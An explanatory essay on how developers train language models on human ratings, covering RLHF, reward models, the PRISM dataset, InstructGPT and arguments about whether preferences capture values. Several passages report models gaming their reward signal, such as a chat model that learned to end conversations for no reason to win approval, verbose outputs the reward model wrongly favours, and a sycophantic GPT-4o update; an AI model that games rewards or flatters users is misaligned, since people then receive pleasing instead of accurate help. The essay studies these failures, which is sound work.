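# The limits of inferring people's values from their agreement with AI outputs

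## How judgments of AI outputs become a training target

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. A likely continuation can be rude, false or dangerous, so developers train the model further to make it a good assistant. They often describe this later stage as aligning the model with human values. Developers can't observe values directly, but they can cheaply collect large numbers of people's reactions to what models write, such as a choice between two answers, a score or a thumbs-up. They treat these reactions as evidence of what people value, and adjust the model so that it gets favourable reactions more often.

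The practice relies on inferring people's values from their agreement with AI outputs. To judge that inference, readers need to know what developers record, from whom, and how they use the records.

A *rater* judges model outputs to produce training or test data, often for pay. An *end user* uses the finished product and may give feedback through votes or thumbs up and down. A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they use or rate it. For example, if an employer puts a job applicant's letter into a chatbot, the applicant is a stakeholder even if they have never used that chatbot.

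Here, a *rating* is any recorded judgment of an output. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another, and a *value* is what the person holds to be important and would give as a reason for the preference. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between preferences and values with a digital assistant that answers a teacher's mail. The teacher values consistency and has turned down requests for thesis extensions before, so the assistant turns down another. But this student has had a family emergency, and the teacher would have said yes. The assistant got it wrong because it had the record of past choices but lacked the values behind them. In a case this serious, care for the student mattered more to the teacher than consistency. Hegemann and colleagues conclude that preferences can be evidence about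 values but are not interchangeable with them.

Research on alignment often blurs the distinction between people's values and their judgments of AI outputs. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely, were often shallow, and were sometimes missing.

### Surveys, votes and paid comparisons

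One way to collect judgments is to use an existing opinion survey. OpinionQA, a test for language models, compares the distribution of a model's answers to survey questions with the distribution of answers from demographic groups. If 60 per cent of a group agree with a statement and 40 per cent disagree, a model that agrees 95 times out of 100 matches the group poorly, even though it usually gives the majority's answer. OpinionQA only measures this mismatch, but a developer who trains a model to reduce it makes the survey answers a training target. The respondents never see an AI output, and their agreement with the model is measured by comparing their answers with its own.

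Crowdsourced ratings come from people who do see outputs. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare two models' replies and mark one as "better", declare a tie or call both bad. The operators combine these votes into a ranking of models. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing on the page defines "better". It also describes a Stanford dataset whose makers presented upvotes from the discussion site Reddit as a measure of helpfulness, although people on Reddit also upvote jokes.

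Developers use people's ratings of AI outputs to train models as well as to rank finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the ratings to build a scoring program, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The landmark example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage in which InstructGPT's developers wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense.

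The instructions given to raters also affect what their ratings can reveal. OpenAI's WebGPT team, which built a model for answering people's questions, gave its contractors a video and detailed guidance to make their comparisons as unambiguous as possible. In its early work on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide what those words meant. The two datasets can look identical in a file, but WebGPT's comparisons record how contractors applied OpenAI's criteria. Anthropic's comparisons from that period are closer to the workers' own preferences, though they don't show what criteria the workers used.

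### From a comparison to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the standard procedure to statisticians. Before raters compare anything, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions reasonably well. But demonstrations are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. People usually find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so developers next ask raters to compare answers.

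The developer collects answers to the same prompt from one or more models, and a rater compares them. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, in which a participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years earlier. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. A standard reward model receives only the prompt, the two answers and a label showing which one the rater preferred.

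**Fitting the reward model.** A reward model is a program that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers often make one out of a language model by removing its final layer, which predicts words, and putting in a part that produces one score. To connect scores with choices, they assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

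Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either. As the gap between the scores widens, the probability that the rater chooses the higher-scoring output approaches 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

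Only the differences between scores are informative, because adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and two terrible answers can differ in score by the same amount as two excellent ones.

Suppose 100 raters compare outputs X and Y, and 75 prefer X. The best fit makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share, so σ(d) = 0.75, where d is the score of X minus the score of Y. Then e^d = 0.75/0.25 = 3, so d = ln 3, or about 1.10. (A real reward model shares its parameters across many comparisons, so it may not match this value for any one pair.) The fitted gap is 1.10 whether the 75 liked X because it was true, because it was short, or because it flattered them. It is also 1.10 if they found X only slightly better while the other 25 found it insulting.

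The same gap in scores can also arise in two different ways. It is 1.10 if one person picks X over Y 75 times out of 100, and also if 75 people would always pick X and 25 would always pick Y. In the first case, it makes some sense to read the gap as strength of preference, because people waver more between options they find nearly equal. In the second, the gap measures the size of the majority. When preferences differ across a population, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its average share of wins.

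The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If Y beats a third output Z by the same 75 to 25, the gaps add up to 2.20, and the formula predicts that X will beat Z nine times out of ten, though people's actual choices may differ.

The developer now has the language model answer many prompts, scores each answer with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, too much of this training will lead the language model to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated outputs that score well but that people dislike. Fitting the reward model accurately to the original comparisons does little to prevent this, because training steers the language model towards outputs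 that were rare or absent among those the raters compared.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a setting, τ, controls the penalty's size. Under the best available compromise, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/τ).

In the earlier example, the score gap is ln 3, so training multiplies the odds of X against Y by 3^(1/τ). If the model was equally likely to produce either one at the start, then at τ = 1 it ends up producing X three times as often as Y, which happens to match the raters' 75–25 split. At τ = 0.5 the ratio is 9 to 1. At τ = 0.1 it is 59,049 to 1, so the model almost never produces Y, the answer that a quarter of the raters preferred. The ratings are the same in all three cases, so how strongly the model favors the majority's answer depends on the τ that the developer chose.

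Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. It does this by expressing each output's score in terms of how much training has changed that output's probability. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, and therefore on the assumption that a single hidden score determines how likely everybody is to choose an output.

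### How much developers still rely on human ratings

Developers now use several other signals alongside human comparisons. For mathematics and code, they can often check an answer automatically, by running the program or comparing the result with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a September 2026 paper on rewards in training, describes the method: a rubric divides the quality of a response into explicit criteria, a language model judges each criterion, and the developer combines the judgments into one number. Developers also use AI feedback in the narrower sense, where a language model replaces the human rater and picks the better of two outputs. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early version of this idea, the model also criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles.

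Human ratings are still used alongside these additions. Liu and colleagues regard automatic checks as complementary to RLHF, since a checker can confirm that a sum is right but cannot assess tone, style or safety. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, and cites work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preferences. Researchers also use rubrics to generate artificial preference data, and use preference data to train programs that write rubrics.

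The companies' own documents are consistent with this picture, though incomplete. The most detailed is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to please and agree with the user. The post explains that OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The update had added a signal based on end users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Before release, OpenAI also tested the candidate model on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The post doesn't give the weights of the reward signals, although it acknowledges that the relative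 weighting shapes the model's behaviour. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had described thumbs data as a way of teaching models to apply the Model Spec's principles, which would make a thumbs up evidence of how to carry out a principle that OpenAI has already chosen.

Anthropic still employs human raters. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic states that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* for Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material. This is weaker evidence, since "preference data" could include choices that an AI model made.

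So two of the leading developers were still paying for human judgments or recording them from users in 2025 and 2026. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents how much those judgments count relative to the other signals.

Developers who use AI judges still infer values from ratings. They fit the Bradley–Terry model as before, with the AI judge's choices in place of human ones. Studies that Liu and colleagues review suggest that this can match human feedback on summarising and dialogue at far lower cost, though any bias in the judge passes into the target. Before any of the older assumptions can apply, the developer must also assume that the AI judge chooses as the relevant people would have chosen. Smart and colleagues call this shift "alignment without humans" and argue that it closes off ways for people to contest the values that a system enacts.

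### From a click to human values

The participant described earlier preferred GPT-4's answer about the South African president. A developer who trains on that choice and calls the result alignment with human values has drawn a series of conclusions from one click.

The developer first assumes that the click records a preference. It may instead record a slip, obedience to a guideline, or what survey researchers call a non-attitude (an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question). The developer then assumes that the preference reflects a value. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite than its rival. The participant may care about truth or about modesty in machines, or may have found the rival's two-word answer curt. The comparison cannot show which reason applied, and the reasons would favour different behaviour on the next question.

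Smart and colleagues read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, while 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 82 per cent figure partly reflects how they chose the papers. They started from four well-known papers, including the one on InstructGPT, and collected work that cited them, which was likely to include many preference-based methods. The figure therefore describes research in the RLHF tradition better than it describes thinking about AI and values in general.

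A rating that a participant gives on one day also shapes the trained model's outputs for as long as the developer keeps the model in service. Smart and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the papers treated values as static, but that figure deserves little weight because pairs of annotators agreed on this item only 51 per cent of the time. The assumption is nevertheless built into the method, because the reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the output but not on the date.

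Next comes the step from raters to everyone else. The model will answer end users who never rated anything, and its answers will affect stakeholders who never use it. To know how far the raters can speak for these people, one would have to know who the raters were. In the same review, 91 per cent of papers named no specific group whose values a model should follow, and only 29 of the 94 gave the number of raters. (The review also reports that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters left the number out. Both figures cannot be right, since together they would imply more than 94 papers.)

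Finally, the developer merges many people's judgments into one score. The usual Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater, so it assumes that all raters share one set of scores and differ only by chance. The simplest refinement that Liu and colleagues describe gives each rater a number, β, that multiplies the score gap. A high β means that the rater's choices follow the shared scores closely, and a β near zero means that they are nearly random. This version still assumes a common standard, so a rater with firm but unusual tastes is represented as an unreliable judge of that standard or, if β is negative, as someone who reverses it. Other versions fit separate scores for individuals or groups, and then someone has to decide whether the AI model should serve the average, each group, each person or some compromise. Liu and colleagues consider that decision, more than fitting richer models,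 the central statistical challenge.

These steps can fail separately. Someone might accept that ratings record real preferences but deny that those preferences express values, or accept both for the raters but deny that the raters represent anyone else. RLHF can be useful even if some steps don't hold perfectly. A developer's claim that raters liked the new model better than the old one depends on very few of the steps, while the claim about human values depends on all of them.

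### PRISM, a dataset that keeps track of its raters

Most collections of ratings can't be used to check these steps, because they record the prompts, the pairs of outputs and which output won, but little or nothing about the people who chose. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, in November and December 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They earned £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average.

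The participants whose ratings make up this alignment dataset each filled in a survey before seeing any model output. It covered age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and experience with language models. Participants described their own values in a few sentences and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. They also used sliders to show how far they agreed that various qualities mattered in a model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. Agreement that a model should reflect their values averaged 54, with answers scattered widely on both sides.

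After the survey, 1,396 of the participants held a total of 8,011 live conversations with AI models. The researchers asked each person for six: two on any subject, two on something that touched their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, and up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, replied to each. Participants scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn for the participant to score. At the end, participants rated how much particular qualities, such as good writing, had influenced their choice, and commented in their own words.

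The design has two features that ordinary comparison data lack. First, the slider records how large a difference the participant saw between two replies. Kirk and colleagues concede that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's, and that using a slider takes more thought than picking a winner. Second, every score is linked to a pseudonymous profile, so researchers can compare what a person said in the survey with what the same person rated highly in conversation. Kirk and colleagues call the survey answers stated preferences and the conversation ratings contextual preferences. They avoid the economists' term "revealed preferences" because it carries assumptions about how choices reflect what people want.

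PRISM is broad for a ratings dataset but far from representative of humanity. The researchers matched its British and American groups to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained, and including those two groups tilts the dataset towards countries that AI research already over-represents. Participants overall are disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models date from 2023 and were told to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM provides little evidence of how people judge a long report or an AI agent's actions over several days. Participants also scored only their own conversations, so nobody rated replies in someone else's conversation about them.

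## The case for learning values from ratings

InstructGPT's developers claimed only that ratings can fit a model to a particular group of people for a particular use. People who defend ratings as a training target start from that claim. Some think the ratings developers already collect are good enough. Others accept many of the complaints about ratings but think better data and better statistics can deal with them.

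### Why ask people at all?

It would be odd to call an AI system's action aligned with human values if no human would endorse it, even after careful thought and with all the facts. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues defend human feedback on this ground in a post on LessWrong, an online forum. They argue that a human value must be one that humans actually hold, so humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values". They don't claim that people report their values well. A rater who is short of time or knows little about the subject can misjudge what their own values imply.

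One commenter objected that people are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and that a sufficiently capable AI system could predict what a committee of humans would say about any proposal. If the predictions were accurate, nobody would need to convene the committee. Bridgers and colleagues replied that checking the predictions' accuracy would itself require human input. That is a good reason not to drop people entirely, but Bridgers and colleagues accept that much less human input could be needed once the predictions have passed the test.

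Bridgers and colleagues define human values as having humans as their source, so no experiment could refute the claim that they do. But the claim is no reason to prefer ratings to any other way of asking people what they value. Bridgers and colleagues think human input should probably go beyond preference judgments. In one of their examples, people deliberate about a series of questions, an AI system drafts principles from their answers, and the people then criticise the draft.

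The usual reason for choosing ratings is that people can often recognise a good output even when they can't state the principle that makes it good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They gave raters a list of six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, including accuracy, clarity and brevity. They also told raters that there were no firm rules for trading one quality off against another, and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

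ROUGE, a standard automatic rule for scoring summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries produced by training on ratings to those produced by optimising ROUGE. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries has a similar weakness, because the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an unusual synonym. A rater comparing two summaries can judge the invented fact to be much worse.

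### What happened with InstructGPT

Defenders can also point out that the method worked. In the Reddit study, people preferred summaries from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, which had learned only by imitation, 43 per cent of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to a wide range of requests and produced InstructGPT.

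OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and answered delicate prompts. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time on the flagging and rankings, but didn't apply the cutoff strictly. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary questionnaire about themselves, three quarters were under 35, the numbers of men and women were fairly even, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training, notes that 90 per cent had an undergraduate or master's degree, and that OpenAI gave no such information for GPT-4.

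The raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, mostly to prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into a test site. Two raters agreed on which of two answers was better 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, who had not taken the screening test and whose ratings they never used for training. These raters agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3 per cent of the time. The researchers on the Reddit project had agreed with each other on summaries about 73 per cent of the time.

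Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no training on human feedback. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. They still preferred it 71 per cent of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt containing examples. InstructGPT had learned from demonstrations as well as ratings, which explains part of this gain, but raters also preferred it to a version that had learned from demonstrations alone. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

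These results have an obvious weakness. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. Success shows that the model has learned what those raters reward, possibly by exploiting quirks in how they work. Ouyang and colleagues had two partial answers. First, the second group of raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first, although both groups came from the same two suppliers and so were not very different. Second, the researchers measured more than which answers raters preferred. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. On tasks where the model should use only the text it receives, it invented information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic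 outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

The gains in truthfulness are the best evidence here for learning values from ratings. During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The raters' choices still made the model more truthful, which most people value.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though most of it uses approval as the measure of success. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, describes human evaluations from its work on adding languages. The model with RLHF beat the model without it by 16 wins to 9 losses, or 64 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Apple used a mixture of human-written and synthetic data, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to human ratings.

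*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment on a live product in which developers randomly assigned users to one of three versions of a chat model, two of them trained to attract "Love" reactions. The more weight the developers gave to predicted Love reactions in training, the more of them users left. The model's tone also became bubblier. The training gave users more of what they clicked on, but the most heavily trained version also learned to score well in an unwanted way, by ending conversations for no good reason.

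In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) avoided the circularity by studying fact-checking, where a rating can be right or wrong. They combined AI and human ratings according to the AI rater's confidence, and the combination did better than either alone. The human raters therefore still knew something that the AI rater didn't, at least about facts.

### Many raters, fewer mistakes

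A rating can contain an error, and raters who agree only 73 per cent of the time must be making some if there is a right answer. The standard reply is that errors average out. Suppose that one of two answers really is better, and that each rater picks it 70 per cent of the time. Ask five raters and take the majority's choice. The majority is right if three, four or all five raters are right, and the probabilities of those cases add up as follows:

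10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which raters are right. With 25 raters, the same calculation for 13 or more correct votes gives about 98 per cent, so a majority vote can be very accurate even when each rater is mediocre. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and there is now a large literature on "epistemic democracy", which means voting to settle questions of fact. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, cite this literature as a reason to expect that a wider range of people will give more accurate feedback about what is true. They add that a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

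Developers don't usually have several raters vote on each comparison. In both OpenAI studies, a single rater judged most comparisons, because this let the researchers cover more of them for the same money. The reward model averages the raters' judgments by fitting one scoring function to many thousands of comparisons, so other raters' choices about similar summaries can outweigh one rater's mistake. To check how much such a function depends on particular raters, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the held-out raters' choices correctly, against 72.4 per cent for raters in the training groups.

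Stiennon and colleagues tested averaging more directly. One rater agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77 per cent of the time. That is close to the 78 per cent or so expected if everybody is equally accurate and errs independently, since 72 per cent agreement between two people would then mean that each is right about 83 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had trained the raters to judge as they did, and the test could not detect mistakes that both groups made, because those would count as agreement.

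Shared mistakes do far more damage than independent ones. Suppose a fifth of all comparisons are misleading: the worse answer sounds more convincing, so each rater picks the better one only 30 per cent of the time. In the rest, each rater is right 80 per cent of the time. A single rater is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, since 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. But a majority of 25 is now right only about 80 per cent of the time, because it gets nearly all the ordinary comparisons right and about 98 per cent of the misleading ones wrong. Adding more raters doesn't help.

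The calculation also assumes that there is one right answer. Suppose that 70 per cent of people want blunt criticism of their essays and 30 per cent want gentle criticism. A majority of a random panel of 25 will prefer blunt criticism about 98 per cent of the time. That result is correct about what most people want, but averaging treats the other 30 per cent's preference as if it were a mistake.

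Averaging is therefore a good defence of ratings about facts and obvious differences in quality. Some critics agree. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think that ratings work reasonably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold stable views about it, and have an interface that records those views accurately. They write that many ordinary rating tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They are more worried about ratings of harm and other contested values, where they report that inconsistent raters lean in one direction rather than scattering evenly.

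People who think current ratings are good enough should change their minds if models kept winning more approval while doing worse on measures that don't depend on approval, such as accuracy or how people's decisions turned out. They should also reconsider if raters from very different backgrounds preferred the model from before it was trained on ratings, or if developers got much better models by throwing out unreliable ratings. Evidence from 2020 supports their view on this last point. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping low-confidence ratings made their reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. But their task was summarising Reddit posts, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model trained on judgments of harm.

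### Repairing the method

The second group of defenders sees noise and disagreement as properties of the data that a better model can describe, so their case doesn't depend on current ratings being good enough. Developers can give each rater a reliability number β and add a term for each comparison to allow for pairs on which nearly everybody wavers. Hierarchical models also estimate each rater's tastes partly from that person's own choices and partly from everybody else's, so that a person with only six ratings doesn't get an extreme estimate.

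If raters disagree because they want different things, developers can train a model that behaves differently for different people. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups, or giving raters from a minority more weight when an output especially affects that minority. They acknowledged that a model adapted to one group can still affect everyone else.

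Conitzer and colleagues want developers to reconsider whom they ask, what they ask for, and how they combine the answers. They suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies to choose a manageable number of raters who can represent everyone the system affects. They also set three conditions for good feedback: people should find it natural to give, it should reveal something about their preferences and values, and developers should be able to train on it. Written comments meet the first two conditions, but developers couldn't train on them with the methods of 2024. Asking people to put answers in alphabetical order would meet the first and third conditions but reveal nothing about what they value.

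Other researchers concentrate on the quality of the ratings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on preference data that humans and AI systems selected and cleaned together. On a private test set, these models agreed with human judgments significantly more often than rival reward models. Language models trained with one of them also outscored those trained with earlier reward models of similar size. This is good evidence that careful curation helps a reward model predict what people will choose, though it doesn't settle whether those choices express their values.

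Ghafouri and colleagues belong partly in this group, because they want to test ratings rather than abandon RLHF. They would show some raters the same item twice, reword some questions and vary the order of the answers, then give less weight to responses that fail these checks. They don't think extra noise terms can replace such tests. A response from someone with no opinion contains no information about values, whereas a response that depends on the wording may contain some, provided the wording stays fixed. A developer who models both as different amounts of noise loses this distinction.

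### Can an inconsistent person have a measurable preference?

Defenders can draw on random utility theory, which economists use to analyse choices, to argue that a person who chooses inconsistently may still have a real preference. Suppose someone compares the same two answers many times and picks A 75 per cent of the time. On this view, A and B each have a stable appeal, but temporary influences, such as a mood or a consideration that happens to come to mind, alter the appeal of both in each comparison. A usually wins because its stable appeal is greater, but B wins when the temporary influences favour it strongly enough.

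If the temporary influences follow the Gumbel probability distribution, this account leads exactly to the Bradley–Terry formula. A 75 per cent share then means that A leads by 1.10, as in the earlier example. A 55 per cent share would mean a lead of 0.20, and a 95 per cent share a lead of 2.94. The measurement depends on wavering, because a person who always chose A would show that they liked it more but not how much more. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many preferences that people form on the spot. They call the 75 per cent case a weak preference that researchers can quantify, and think training on it can be defensible.

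The measurement requires repeated choices, however. With 100 independent choices, the standard error on a 75 per cent share is about 4 percentage points, and with ten it is about 14. Developers who ask each rater only once can't tell whether individual raters waver or whether they split into two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that random utility models don't separate weak preferences from the responses of people who have no preference, or from variation that follows features the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers. If a rater with no view picks whichever answer comes first 75 per cent of the time, and A always comes first, the formula will give A a lead of 1.10 that comes only from its position.

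A developer can fix this problem by shuffling the order, which brings A's share down to 50 per cent. Length is harder to correct for because it is part of the answer itself. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models had learned to write longer summaries. When they adjusted for length, people's preference for their larger model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65 per cent. Researchers can correct for such a feature, but they first have to suspect that it affects ratings and decide that it shouldn't count. That decision isn't obvious for length, since a longer summary may also be more complete.

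The random-utility defence would fail for a topic if people's shares changed with irrelevant details. If someone picks A 75 per cent of the time under one wording and 25 per cent under another that means the same, the pooled share is 50 per cent. By the formula, that share would mean the person is indifferent, which is wrong under either wording.

People who want to repair RLHF in general should give up on ratings of contested values if few of those ratings stay stable after developers clarify the questions, shuffle the answers and allow for differences between raters, or if the stable ratings fail to predict what the same people choose or endorse elsewhere. Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeated questions would provide some evidence, but in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

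## The case that preferences are the wrong target

Cleaner ratings and better statistics are worth having only if developers should be trying to recover people's preferences, and some researchers think they shouldn't. These researchers accept that people have preferences and that ratings can reveal some of them, but they deny that giving people what they prefer is enough to align an AI system with their values.

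The broadest version of the argument comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the approach they oppose "preferentist" and describe it as a cluster of four claims:

- People act, roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences, and a single number can represent how well an outcome satisfies them.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is, and developers should design AI systems to do the same.
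- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most work on alignment relies on at least two of these assumptions. RLHF and DPO are clear examples because both treat raters' choices as evidence of a single score that the model should maximise. The paper covers so many topics that it keeps each argument short, and it doesn't claim to settle any one point.

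### Why people prefer what they prefer

In the theory that RLHF borrows from economics, a preference is just a ranking of option A above option B. The ranking is the same whether someone is disposed to choose A, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered, and it leaves out their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, which usually involve ideas such as honesty, humour or health. Philosophers call these *thick* concepts because they both describe and evaluate, whereas a *thin* concept such as "better" only evaluates.

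Raters' reasons matter most when a model is used in a new situation. Suppose a rater compares two replies to someone with a rash and prefers the one that suggests seeing a doctor to the one that guesses at a diagnosis. The rater may have rejected the guess because it was wrong, and would then welcome a diagnosis from a more accurate model. Or the rater may think that no chatbot should diagnose people, in which case better accuracy wouldn't change the preference. The developer can't tell which from the comparison alone.

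Defenders can answer that developers collect thousands of comparisons. If some include correct diagnoses, the raters' choices will show whether accuracy was the issue. But if every diagnosis in the data is wrong, more comparisons of the same sort won't help.

A more sophisticated defense treats qualities such as helpfulness and honesty as features of an output, and uses comparisons to learn how much weight each deserves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but think it oversimplifies the concepts, because judging whether an answer was helpful requires working out what the person was trying to do and whether the answer got them closer to it. They grant, however, that language models seem to learn a good deal about evaluative words from ordinary text. This helps the defenders, since a reward model built from a language model may start with a fairly good concept of honesty and need the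 comparisons only to learn that honesty counts. InstructGPT did become more truthful, although its reward model learned from rankings without reasons. The critics are right that a ranking omits the reasons, but how much this damages the trained model depends on the data and on what the model had already learned.

### Values with no common scale

A reward model gives every output one number, so any two outputs either tie or have a winner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some choices don't fit this pattern. Their example is a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person might think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a small bonus for emigrating, such as a free flight, should settle the matter, but for many people it wouldn't.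 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments showing that people's preferences are incomplete in this way.

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a gap. Suppose that a torn person, asked many times to choose between staying and emigrating, chooses to stay half the time, whether or not emigrating comes with the free flight. But when choosing between emigrating with and without the free flight, they always take the flight. The even splits imply that all three options have the same score, so the model wrongly predicts that they would turn down the flight half the time. A more flexible statistical model could describe these choices, but it still wouldn't show which country was better for the person, because on the critics' view neither is.

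Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a choice like this in three stages. People first evaluate the options separately on each value that matters, here freedom and security. Then they try to weigh the values against each other, and may fail. Finally, they decide even if they couldn't weigh the values, and a rating records only that decision.

In many everyday situations, people weigh values against each other without much trouble. They trade quality against cost when they buy groceries, and correctness against length when they want help with maths homework. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work there if the AI system has a narrow job and limited abilities. Most chatbot requests are probably more like homework help than like deciding whether to emigrate. The objection is stronger against an assistant that advises people on their whole lives, and against any claim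 that one reward model captures what they value.

Incomparable options also cause trouble for the idea of satisfying everybody's combined preferences. Its defenders often rely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a utility function Uᵢ represents each person's preferences, that another represents the AI system's, that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's:

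U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

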